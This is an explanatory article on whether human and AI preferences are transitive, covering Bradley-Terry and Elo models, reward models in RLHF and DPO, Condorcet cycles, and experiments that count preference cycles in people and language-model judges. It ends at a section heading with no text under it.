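# Are human preferences transitive? Elo-style ranking, reward models and learning from general preferences

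## What do Elo scores and reward models assume about preferences?

A preference is transitive when anyone who prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C. Many ranking methods assume a statistical version of this. They use the results of comparisons or games between two things at a time to give each thing one number, such as a rating for a chess player, a leaderboard score for a language model, or a "reward" for a piece of text that a language model has written. Because numbers have an order, they can't represent a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, where no three ratings will predict who wins each match-up.

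The question matters for language models because developers train them on comparisons. A person reads a prompt (a question or an instruction) and two responses to it, and picks the better one. Developers use many such picks to fit a network that scores responses, then train the language model to write responses that score well. Here the language model is a *policy*, which gives a probability distribution over possible responses for each prompt.

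### Preferences as probabilities

People disagree with each other, and the same person may answer differently at different times, so we describe preferences with probabilities. P(A ≻ B) is the chance that a randomly drawn judge prefers A to B, and "A beats B" means that this chance is above one half. A value of 0.7 could mean that 70% of people always prefer A, or that everybody prefers A 70% of the time.

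Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, start from a general preference oracle, which takes a prompt and two responses, A and B, and picks A with probability P(A ≻ B). The only restriction is that P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ A) = 1, so the probability for one pair of responses doesn't constrain the probability for another. The oracle can therefore produce a cycle in which A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 90% of the time. A crowd can produce a cycle even if each member ranks the options consistently. A single judge can too when different aspects of the options decide different comparisons, as Cattelan (2012) notes in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*.

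Two conditions relate the win rates of different pairs. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires that if A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) points out that this is ordinary transitivity applied to majorities. *Strong stochastic transitivity* adds that A must beat C at a rate at least as high as the larger of the other two. For example, if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, then A should beat C at least 90% of the time, because A is better than B and should do at least as well against C.

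### One score per option: Bradley-Terry and Elo

The usual way to get from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published it in the 1920s for chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, a history that Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) tell in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. Each option has a positive strength w, and

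P(A ≻ B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)).

It works like a raffle in which A holds w(A) tickets and B holds w(B). With seven tickets against three, A wins 70% of the draws. Taking logarithms, s = ln w, gives the form that machine learning uses:

P(A ≻ B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The log-odds that A beats B, ln [P(A ≻ B) / P(B ≻ A)], equal A's score minus B's score, so adding the same constant to every score does not change these odds.

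*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from a model of a judge who perceives each option's true score plus independent random noise and picks whichever looks higher. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the choice probabilities are exactly those of Bradley-Terry. Normally distributed noise gives the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which usually fits data very similarly, according to Hamilton and colleagues. Both models assume transitivity because the underlying scores stay fixed, even though the judge's verdicts vary.

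Elo ratings are the same model in different units. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, designed them for the United States Chess Federation. In the form now common, the expected result for A against B is

E(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R(A) − R(B))/400)).

Setting R = (400 / ln 10) × s, or about 173.7 × s, turns this into the Bradley-Terry formula. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. According to the University at Buffalo's course notes *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), the 400 was chosen because the American chess federation already grouped players into classes 200 points wide, and Elo wanted a 200-point lead to mean roughly a 75% chance of winning. Using 400 in the denominator gives 76%.

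After each game the ratings move:

R(A) ← R(A) + K (S − E(A)), R(B) ← R(B) − K (S − E(A)).

Here S is 1 if A won, ½ if A drew and 0 if A lost, and K scales the rating change. With K = 32, the winner takes 16 points from an equally rated opponent, 29 from one rated 400 points higher and 3 from one rated 400 points lower.

This rule is a way of fitting the Bradley-Terry model. The derivative of the log-probability of the observed result with respect to s(A) is 1 − P(A ≻ B) if A won and −P(A ≻ B) if A lost, which in both cases is S − E(A). Each Elo update is therefore a small step towards scores that make the latest result more likely. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024) note in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* that this is stochastic gradient descent. They also prove that if results follow a Bradley-Terry model, a version of Elo with capped ratings, averaged over enough games,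 comes close to the true scores with high probability. If all the results are already available, one can fit every score at once instead of updating after each game. Király and Qian (2017), in *Modelling Competitive Sports*, find Elo and Bradley-Terry so close that they propose the joint name "Bradley-Terry-Élő".

Elo himself worked with the normal curve, and the World Chess Federation still uses his table. According to *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021), his original update was not quite a gradient step for the normal-curve model, but people now nearly always pair the Elo algorithm with Bradley-Terry.

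### From comparisons to a trained language model

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect reward, which somebody has to specify. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer to an open question, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns the reward from human judgements. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form of RLHF to work in 2011 on learning from pairwise preferences. The standard recipe for language models has three steps.

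Developers start with a model trained on a large body of text and on example answers, called the *reference policy*. This model or another one writes two responses to each prompt, and a labeller picks one.

A *reward model* is a network r that takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs one number. Training minimises the average of −ln σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over the labelled pairs, which is again the Bradley-Terry fit. Each chess player has a separate rating that only their games can change, whereas the network computes its score from the text, so it can score responses that no labeller has seen. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to distinguish reward models from language model leaderboards, which compare whole models and give each its own score. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025)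 describes the Bradley-Terry form as the canonical reward model and calls it a useful approximation that often works well.

*Policy training.* The developers then adjust the policy π to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term is the *KL penalty*. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average, over responses written by the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between the new policy's probability and the reference policy's. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy moves away from the reference, and β sets how heavily it is weighted. Ye and colleagues use the penalty because a model of preferences is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from, labellers make mistakes, and the policy could otherwise collapse onto a single response.

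The problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference policy writes A and B equally often, and judges prefer A 70% of the time, a reward gap of ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. With β = 1 the trained policy writes A and B in the ratio 7 to 3. With β = 0.1 the ratio is about 4,800 to 1. So the sizes of the gaps between rewards matter, as well as the order.

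Kaufmann and colleagues list some practical benefits of a separate reward model: developers can fit it with ordinary supervised learning, test it on its own, and use it to keep training the policy on prompts that have no human labels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, does without a separate reward model. It rearranges the solution above to write the reward as β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt, then fits the policy directly to the comparisons. As Raheja and Pochhi (2026) observe in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, DPO still assumes that each response has one score.

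### Why a single score rules out cycles

If every option has a score and the option with the higher score wins the majority, majority preferences can't form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Then their scores satisfy s(A) > s(B) > s(C) > s(A), so s(A) > s(A), which is impossible. The same argument rules out longer cycles.

The argument holds for any curve that rises with the difference in scores and passes through one half at zero, including the logistic curve σ. It also holds for a reward network of any size. A larger network can compute a subtler score, but it still outputs one number per response, and those numbers put the responses to a given prompt in order.

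Such a curve also implies strong stochastic transitivity. The gap from A to C is the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. If neither of these two gaps is negative, their sum is at least as large as either one, so the probability that A beats C is at least as high as the probability that A beats B or that B beats C.

There is a converse for finite sets of options. If majorities are transitive, one can line the options up and use their positions as scores, and these scores will name every majority winner correctly. They need not get the percentages right, though, and Bradley-Terry is a claim about percentages. It requires log-odds to add:

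log-odds(A over C) = log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C).

Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, so the odds are 7 to 3 in each case. The Bradley-Terry model adds log-odds, which is the same as multiplying odds, so it predicts that A beats C with odds of 49 to 9, or 84.5% of the time. On the Elo scale, each 70% chance is a lead of 147 points, and the combined lead of 294 points gives the same 84.5%. This prediction requires no comparisons between A and C. If judges then prefer A to C only 75% of the time, the model is wrong about these three options, even though the preferences contain no cycle. The prediction also depends on the curve used to convert score differences into probabilities. With normally distributed noise, it would be 85.3%.

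Hamilton and colleagues give an equivalent condition, the product rule. If each of the three pairs is compared once, the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A must equal the chance that all three results are reversed. In the example, both are 7.6%. Under Bradley-Terry, circular results can therefore occur by chance, but neither direction can be more likely than the other. The fitted scores could not reflect a favoured direction anyway. For a given schedule of comparisons, they depend only on how many times each option won, and a circle of three results gives each option one win in either direction.

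### From the strictest assumption to none

The table shows how often A can beat C under each assumption if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time.

| Assumption | What it requires | How often A may beat C |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Log-odds add | Exactly 84.5% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least the larger of the other two rates | 70% to 100% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least half the time | 50% to 100% |
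| No restriction (general preference oracle) | P(A ≻ C) + P(C ≻ A) = 1 | 0% to 100% |

Each row permits everything the row above it does, and other assumptions fall between the rows. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) explicitly adopts one between Bradley-Terry and strong transitivity, in which each option has a single score but the curve need not be logistic.

Strict assumptions make preferences much easier to estimate. Fang and colleagues note that n options have n(n − 1)/2 pairs, while Bradley-Terry needs only n − 1 score differences. For 129 language models, that is 8,256 pairs against 128 score differences. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah and colleagues, 2015) shows that under strong transitivity the error in estimating the whole table of probabilities shrinks roughly as 1/n as the number of options grows, but under weak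 transitivity no method can guarantee that the error will shrink at all.

Critics of scores object to different rows of the table. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) objects mainly to the top row, additivity. It considers games in which A beats both B and C slightly more often than not, say 60% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time. There is no cycle, and A is clearly the best. But the percentages break strong transitivity, and Elo can rate B above A.

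Ye and colleagues go further and reject transitivity itself, citing research on intransitive human choices and the mixing of different groups' preferences. They add that Bradley-Terry reward models agree with human labels only about 70% of the time. This is weak evidence for their case, because if judges split 70 to 30 on every pair, a perfect model of their preferences would also agree with only 70% of individual labels, whether or not those preferences contained cycles.

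When only the Bradley-Terry model fails, there may still be a true ranking, but the fitted scores misstate the odds or sometimes the order. When weak transitivity fails, no ranking of the options agrees with every majority, and *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) warns that results from score-based models then become difficult to interpret.

There is abundant evidence against the top row. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested Bradley-Terry on eight datasets, including chess, tennis, Go and people's votes between language models on the website Chatbot Arena. For most datasets, they fitted ratings on some of the games, then checked whether adding the two competitors' ratings as separate terms improved a Bradley-Terry fit to the remaining games. If the model were true, any improvement would be only noise. The improvement was larger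 than that, and with a variant of the test for Chatbot Arena, they rejected the model on all eight datasets.

However, data can fail a test of the Bradley-Terry model without containing a cycle. Players improving or declining over the years would be enough to cause a failure, and Tang and colleagues found signs of changing skill in their data. A perfectly transitive game would also fail if its log-odds did not add. Showing that a cycle exists requires enough comparisons of every pair in it to establish that each majority is real, but in most of the datasets Tang and colleagues were concerned with, most pairs had never been compared.

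## How can people with consistent preferences produce a cyclic majority?

### Three groups in a circle

Suppose a third of the judges rank three responses A-B-C from best to worst, another third rank them B-C-A, and the rest rank them C-A-B. The A-B-C and C-A-B groups both put A above B, so A beats B two thirds of the time. By the same count, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. Each judge has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle because a different pair of groups makes up each majority. This is the Condorcet paradox, named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician, and such a cycle is usually called a *Condorcet cycle*.

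Judges with consistent rankings can only produce cycles of limited strength. Each judge can agree with at most two of the three statements "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A". The percentages of judges who agree with each statement therefore add up to at most 200%, so the weakest majority can't exceed two thirds. A general preference oracle has no such limit. The cycle of 70%, 70% and 90% in the previous section adds up to 230%, so at least 30% of the judges would need circular preferences themselves.

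A cycle of three also requires each response to be somebody's last choice. Suppose nobody puts B last. Then everyone who prefers A to B must rank them A-B-C, so if these people are a majority, A beats C as well. Likewise, if C beats B, it also beats A. If neither beats B, then B wins both of its comparisons (ignoring ties). In every case one response beats the other two. For example, if three responses differ only in length, and each judge prefers responses closer to their own ideal length, nobody will put the middle one last, so there can be no cycle. Cycles become possible when people also disagree about something else, such as tone.

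*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are unlikely to be transitive when developers pool the judgements of many raters. Condorcet's paradox shows only that transitivity can fail. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations that divide a population at random among the six possible rankings of three responses. About 6% of these divisions produced a cycle, so with three responses, most random mixtures of consistent people have transitive majority preferences. A larger set of responses, however, has many more triples in which a cycle could occur.

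### One judge with several criteria

A single judge can produce a cycle too. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that circular preferences are to be expected when people judge by many criteria. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, gives a simple rule that has this effect. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are imprecise. If two applicants' IQ scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer picks the brighter one, and otherwise the more experienced one. Here are some numbers that fit the example:

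| Applicant | IQ | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 6 years |
| B | 123 | 4 years |
| C | 126 | 2 years |

A and B are within 3 points of each other, so A wins on experience. B beats C for the same reason. But C is 6 points above A, so C beats A. Ignoring each small difference is reasonable, but the two add up to a large one.

Tversky designed a set of gambles on this principle. The chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in steps of 1/24, while the prize fell from $5 to $4 in steps of 25 cents. Someone who overlooks a difference of 1/24 will choose the bigger prize in each neighbouring pair, but may choose the better odds when comparing the first and last gambles.

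These rules throw away information, but a judge who takes everything into account can also go round in a circle. In Tversky's *additive difference model*, the judge compares two options one criterion at a time and adds up the advantages and disadvantages. The judge prefers A to B if

φ₁(u₁(A) − u₁(B)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(A) − uₙ(B)) > 0.

Here uᵢ(A) is A's value on criterion i. The increasing function φᵢ sets how much a difference on that criterion counts, and an advantage counts as much as a disadvantage of the same size. If every φᵢ is linear, so that doubling a difference doubles its effect, the sum is a total score for A minus a total score for B, and preferences are transitive. Tversky proved that with three or more criteria, only linear functions guarantee transitivity. With two criteria, transitivity requires φ₁ and φ₂ to have the same shape, apart from a change of units. With one criterion,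 preferences are always transitive.

Consider a judge who marks three responses on accuracy, clarity and brevity:

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose a judge scores A, B and C on three criteria. The order is A-B-C on accuracy, B-C-A on clarity and C-A-B on brevity, with one point between neighbours. A is then one point better than B on accuracy and on brevity, and two points worse on clarity. If all points count equally, A and B tie. But if the second point of a difference matters less than the first, so that a difference of d counts as √d, A gains 1 + 1 and loses 1.41, so A beats B. B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. If big differences count more than proportionally, the cycle reverses. This is the Condorcet paradox with criteria in place of groups of people. The limit of two thirds doesn't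 apply here, because a judge who always follows the square-root rule will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A every time.

Whether people judge this way may depend on how the options are presented. Tversky expected people to form an overall value for each option if they see the options one at a time, and to compare criterion by criterion if they get the information one criterion at a time. If so, labellers who are asked which response is more accurate, then which is clearer, and finally which is better overall would be more prone to cycles than labellers who score each response separately. Tversky reported circular choices in experiments, but Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* that there is no unambiguous evidence of them in individuals.

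### Models can form a cycle when responses do not

People also compare policies by having each one write a response and asking a judge to pick the better one. The chance that one policy beats another is the average of P(y ≻ y′) over their respective responses y and y′. These averages can form a cycle even if every response has a true score and the higher-scoring response always wins.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with nine possible responses, whose scores are the numbers 1 to 9. Each of three policies writes one of three responses, with equal probability:

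| Policy | Scores of its responses |
|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 |

Each matchup has nine equally likely pairs of responses. A wins five of them against B, because its 2 and 4 each beat only the 1, while its 9 beats all three of B's responses. B wins five against C, because its 1 never wins, its 6 beats the 3 and the 5, and its 8 beats everything. C wins five against A, because its 3 beats the 2, and its 5 and 7 each beat the 2 and the 4. So each policy beats the next 5/9 of the time, or 55.6%.

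The policies behave like *intransitive dice*, which Martin Gardner popularised in 1970. *Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections* (2025) notes that each die's chance of beating the next can be close to 3/4 if the dice have suitable numbers. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) reports a proof that the chance that three random dice of one kind form a cycle approaches 1/4 as the number of sides grows.

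The cycle doesn't depend on the judge in the example never making a mistake. If judges instead follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with the same nine numbers as scores, A beats B 50.3% of the time, B beats C 53.0% of the time and C beats A 53.0% of the time. A reward model could then give the correct probability for every pair of responses, but no Elo ratings for the three policies could correctly predict the more frequent winner in all three matchups. So a cycle among language models on a leaderboard doesn't show that people's preferences between responses are cyclic.

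We can't use average reward to predict which policy wins either. All three policies have an average score of 5. If the top response scored 12 instead of 9, A would have the highest average, but a judge who always picks the higher-scoring response would still prefer C to A 5/9 of the time. This matters less if developers can train any policy, since one that always wrote the top response would never lose to any of the three.

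Munos and colleagues also use the nine numbers as the scores that three people give to three responses. One person gives A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and 3, another gives them 4, 6 and 5, and the third gives them 9, 8 and 7. The same person now scores both responses in each comparison, so there are three cases to count instead of nine. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each for two people out of three, as in the three-group paradox. The same cycle could arise among three models with a single consistent judge and three prompts in place of the three people. Each model would write a better response than the next on two prompts out of three, and the last would do the same against the first.

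### When can a reward model match every majority?

As the previous section showed, no reward model can match every majority if the majority preferences form a cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that if there is no cycle, a reward model can match every majority for any finite set of three or more responses with no tied pairs.

Suitable scores exist whenever there are no cycles. To find them, we can line up the responses one at a time, placing each new response just in front of the first one it beats, or at the end if it beats none. Everything ahead of the new response then beats it, so each response in the line always beats the one directly behind it. Each also beats everything further back, because if a response beat one nearer the front, that win and the chain of wins between them would form a cycle. Scores that fall from front to back therefore match every majority.

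Checking triples is enough to tell whether there are any cycles. Suppose the shortest cycle had four or more responses, starting with A beating B and ending with Z beating A. If B beats Z, then A, B and Z form a cycle of three. If Z beats B, dropping A leaves a shorter cycle. Both cases contradict the assumption, so the shortest cycle must have three responses.

The theorem requires the reward model's scores to get only the order right, not the percentages. But the scores must match every majority, so a single cycle anywhere in the set counts as failure, however narrow the majorities and however bad the responses.

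### How likely is a cycle among many responses?

Liu and colleagues go on to argue that with enough responses, failure is almost certain. They assume that each of m labellers independently ranks all n responses according to the *Luce model*. Every response has a positive weight λ. A labeller chooses a top response with probability proportional to its weight, removes it, chooses the next from those remaining in the same way, and continues until the ranking is complete. If there are at least three labellers and all the weights lie between two positive bounds, a and b, then

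P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that depend on m, a and b. The chance of avoiding a cycle thus shrinks exponentially as the number of responses grows.

The proof is simplest for three labellers and equal weights. All six rankings of a triple are then equally likely, so the three labellers can hold 6³ = 216 equally likely combinations of rankings. A cycle occurs only if they hold the three rankings of the Condorcet paradox, one each. There are six ways to distribute those rankings and two directions for the cycle, so 12 of the 216 combinations, or 1 in 18, are cyclic. We can divide n responses into ⌊n/3⌋ triples that share no responses. These triples are independent, so the chance that none is cyclic is (17/18)^⌊n/3⌋, which is 56% for 30 responses, 15% for 100 and 0.3% for 300. The true chance of avoiding a cycle is much lower, since the calculation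 uses only ten of the 4,060 triples that 30 responses contain. On average, about 226 of the 4,060 would be cyclic.

However, these cycles occur in the majorities of a small panel. Under the Luce model, a labeller ranks A above B with probability λ(A) / (λ(A) + λ(B)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. A reward model with scores ln λ would therefore give the exact preference probability for every pair in the whole population of labellers, and that population's majorities would contain no cycles. If three responses have weights λ of 4, 2 and 1, a panel of three labellers has a 2.5% chance of producing a cycle, but a panel of 101 has a chance below 0.1%.

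The bound weakens quickly as the panel grows. With unequal weights, the proof guarantees only that each triple is cyclic with probability at least (a²/6b²)^m. If b is twice a and there are eleven labellers, this is less than one in a quadrillion, so the guarantee is useless for any number of responses that anyone could compare. With equal weights, the constants don't depend on the size of the panel, because the population is split 50-50 on every pair and chance decides each majority however many labellers there are.

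Liu and colleagues conclude that training with reward models can't fully capture human preferences. This is true if the three labellers are the only people whose preferences matter, because their cycle is then real. Developers usually want to please a much larger population, though, and for them the result shows only that the majority view of a few people is an unreliable guide to what that population prefers. A population made up of groups with different tastes, like the three equal groups, could still have a cycle no matter how many people were asked. But a Luce model with a single set of weights has no such groups, so the theorem doesn't show how common these cycles are.

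The bounds on the weights are another restriction, because they imply that every labeller has at least an a/(a + b) chance of preferring the worst response to the best. That is plausible for a set of similarly good answers, but not for one that includes gibberish. Liu and colleagues point out that in practice labellers usually rank only a few responses.

Near-ties make cycles much more likely. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* shows that in its voting model, if every pairwise contest is close to tied, all patterns of majorities become equally likely as the number of voters grows. With three options, two of the eight patterns are cycles, so the chance of a cycle approaches 25%. With ten options, the chance of no cycle approaches 10!/2⁴⁵, or about one in ten million. But when two options are nearly tied, ranking them in the wrong order disappoints only slightly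 more people than ranking them correctly.

The position of the cycle also matters. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, A beats B 51% of the time, B beats C 51% of the time and C beats A 54% of the time, but a fourth response, D, beats A 53% of the time, B 52% and C 51%. D is a *Condorcet winner*, a response that beats every other by majority. No scores can match all six majorities, but the order D-C-A-B matches all except B's 51-49 majority over C. A policy trained to write the response with the highest score would still write D.

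More generally, if there are no ties, the responses fall into tiers. Each tier is either a single response or a set that forms a cycle, and every response beats all those in lower tiers. A Condorcet winner exists exactly when the top tier contains one response, regardless of any cycles in lower tiers.

Condorcet winners also become rare in Liu and colleagues' model, which they use to argue that training directly on comparisons would preserve a variety of responses. With m labellers and n responses, the probability that a winner exists falls roughly as n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), which is 1/√n for three labellers and close to 1/n for a large panel. But this result also keeps the panel fixed while the number of responses grows. If the set of responses is fixed and one has a larger weight than any other, a large enough panel will almost certainly make it the Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues leave open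 what happens when both grow together.

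## Are cycles found in the judgements of people and of AI models?

### Experiments on people

May tested his argument on 62 college students, who chose between imaginary marriage partners two at a time. A was very intelligent, plain and well off. B was intelligent, very good-looking and poor. C was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. The partners' rankings on intelligence, looks and wealth follow the same circular pattern as the three responses' rankings on accuracy, clarity and brevity in the previous section. The students preferred A to B by 39 to 23, B to C by 57 to 5, and C to A by 33 to 29. These majorities form a cycle, and 17 of the students also gave circular answers individually.

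Both results are weaker than they look. If students in general were evenly divided between C and A, a sample of 62 would still split at least as unevenly as 33 to 29 about 70% of the time. The 17 cycles could also arise without cyclic preferences. Suppose every student prefers B to C but tosses a coin for each of the other two choices. About a quarter of them, 15 or 16 students, will then pick A over B, B over C and C over A, and nobody will form the opposite cycle. These students' preferences contain two ties and no cycle. Their choices do violate the Bradley-Terry model, which makes cycles in both directions equally likely even if each student has their own scores, whereas all 17 of May's students went the same way.

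Chance produces cycles in pairwise judgements. A judge who flips a coin for each of three pairs will produce a cycle 25% of the time. A judge with a real ranking can also produce one, and in the Bradley-Terry example with rates of 70%, 70% and 84.5%, this happens 15% of the time when each pair is compared once. A count of cycles therefore means little without a *null model*, which gives the number to expect from a judge who is noisy but transitive.

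Tversky dealt with noise by repeating each choice. Eight students chose between each pair of his five gambles 20 times, and most of them made the circular choices he had predicted. But he had picked these eight from 18 volunteers because they showed signs of circular choices in a preliminary session, so his experiment could show that such people exist but not how common they are.

### A mixture of consistent rankings

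Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober replied that a person's preferences may change from one occasion to the next. If someone has a consistent ranking each time they choose, but not always the same one, their combined choices over many sessions can form a cycle for the same reason that the votes of three groups can.

This theory is testable, because the limit on cycles among consistent judges applies to such a person too. The rates at which they choose A over B, B over C and C over A can add up to at most 200%, or, in the usual form,

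P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) − P(A ≻ C) ≤ 1

for every way of labelling the three options. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, note that with up to five options, choice rates that meet this condition for every triple always fit some mixture of rankings.

The mixture test and weak stochastic transitivity are different conditions, and data can pass either one while failing the other:

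| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak transitivity | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 84.5% | Passes | Passes |
| 66.7% | 66.7% | 33.3% | Fails | Passes |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | Passes | Fails |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | Fails | Fails |

Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed earlier data and ran a similar experiment with 18 people. They found that a mixture of transitive rankings fitted nearly everyone's choices. If they are right, those people never hold circular preferences at any one moment, which makes them rational in the sense that psychologists care about. Even so, no set of reward model scores can match the cycle in the second row of the table, whether it comes from three groups of people or from one person in three moods.

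The psychologist Michael Birnbaum objects that choice rates discard information about which answers occurred together. Suppose someone follows the cycle A-B-C-A in half of their sessions and the reverse cycle in the other half. They are never transitive, but their choice rates are 50% for every pair, so they pass both tests. Birnbaum looks at whole sets of answers instead. In 2024 Ranyard and colleagues were still comparing rival explanations of transitivity violations. Researchers now disagree mostly about how many people choose in circles, and few think that most people do so with simple gambles.

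Song and colleagues gave the same kind of gambles to ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 language models. They used three of Tversky's sets and two newer ones, wrote the odds and prizes in six formats, and collected 60,000 choices. For each model, set and format, they calculated how well each transitive theory explained the choices compared with a theory with no restrictions. Eleven of the 600 results were substantial evidence against transitivity, ten against the mixture of rankings and one against weak transitivity. All 11 came from models that Meta had tuned for chat or instructions.

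However, a model could pass both tests without having any preferences between gambles. Song and colleagues showed each model every pair in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picked the first gamble shown would choose each gamble in a pair exactly half the time.

### How often do AI judges go round in a circle?

Developers often use a language model instead of a human judge because it's cheaper. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) collected 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers to questions, then tested how well AI judges predicted them. They also checked three of the judges for cycles. GPT-4o violated transitivity 4.7% of the time, Llama-4 Scout 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 15.3%.

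These rates are hard to interpret because Jahan and colleagues give neither the number of triples nor a null model. They also call a triple untestable if the first two comparisons rule out a cycle, for example when B beats both A and C. If they left such triples out of the total, the coin-flipping judge's rate would be 50%, because once A has beaten B and B has beaten C, the third flip completes a cycle half the time. All three models are well below that. But a judge with a perfectly consistent ranking and some noise in its choices could reach 15%, as in the example above.

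In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a much higher figure of 67.96% non-transitivity for the judge Qwen2.5-Max, but this is a percentage of responses, not of triples. For each question, they had the judge compare every pair of responses from seven language models in both orders, and counted a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. A response counts towards the 67.96% if it belongs to a group of three or more in which a chain of wins or ties leads from any response to any other, excluding groups where everything is tied.

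One reversed result can put every response in a cyclic group. Suppose a judge ranks seven responses consistently, except that the last beats the first. All seven then belong to a cyclic group, so the measure is 100%, although only 5 of the 35 triples are cycles. A judge who flipped a coin for each pair would score about 96%. The measure also counts cases with no cycle of wins, such as A tied with B, B tied with C, and A beating C.

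Yu and colleagues then trained smaller judges on Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts. When they removed the verdicts that conflicted with a consistent order, about a fifth of the data, the trained judges' average score fell from 64.28% to 50.50%. Removing a random fifth had little effect. Removing the conflicting verdicts, however, raised agreement with human labels only from 66.5% to 67.1%, so those verdicts evidently contained little that helped to predict human choices.

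Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, counted triples directly. They asked three small open models, with seven or eight billion parameters, which of two homeless households was more vulnerable, or which of two emergency patients a hospital should see first. Their measure is Kendall and Babington Smith's *coefficient of consistency* from 1940:

ζ = 1 − (number of circular triples) / (largest possible number).

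For long lists, at most about a quarter of triples can be circular, so a judge that picks at random scores close to zero. The models scored between 0.79 and 0.93, meaning about 2% to 5% of triples were circular.

Pokharel and colleagues argue that these cycles don't look like Bradley-Terry noise, but the trend they cite can't settle the question. If a list of equally spaced items gets longer, most triples contain items that are far apart and easy to rank, so the share of circular triples should shrink roughly as 1/n². They found that the share stayed about the same as the number of cases grew. However, they made the shorter lists by drawing cases at random from the full list, and a random subset has on average the same share of circular triples as the whole, whatever caused them. The steady share therefore follows from the design and isn't evidence for or against Bradley-Terry.

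The choice of null model matters most in Jee and Shaw (2026), *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, which covers larger commercial models. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each made 20,000 choices between pairs from a list of 200 films. Depending on the model, between 3.8% and 12.7% of triples formed cycles, compared with between 16.1% and 19.9% for simulated judges who chose with the probabilities given by the fitted Bradley-Terry scores. Jee and Shaw conclude that the models are more coherent than Bradley-Terry assumes.

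That comparison makes the models look better than they are. Jee and Shaw set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. When they repeated a comparison ten times, the models gave the same answer at least 96% of the time on average. Bradley-Terry treats every choice as a fresh random draw, which these choices were not. A judge who always follows one ranking would produce no cycles, so by that standard 3.8% is too many. Jee and Shaw randomized the order in which the models saw the films, which may have caused some of the cycles.

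### Violations that noise does not explain

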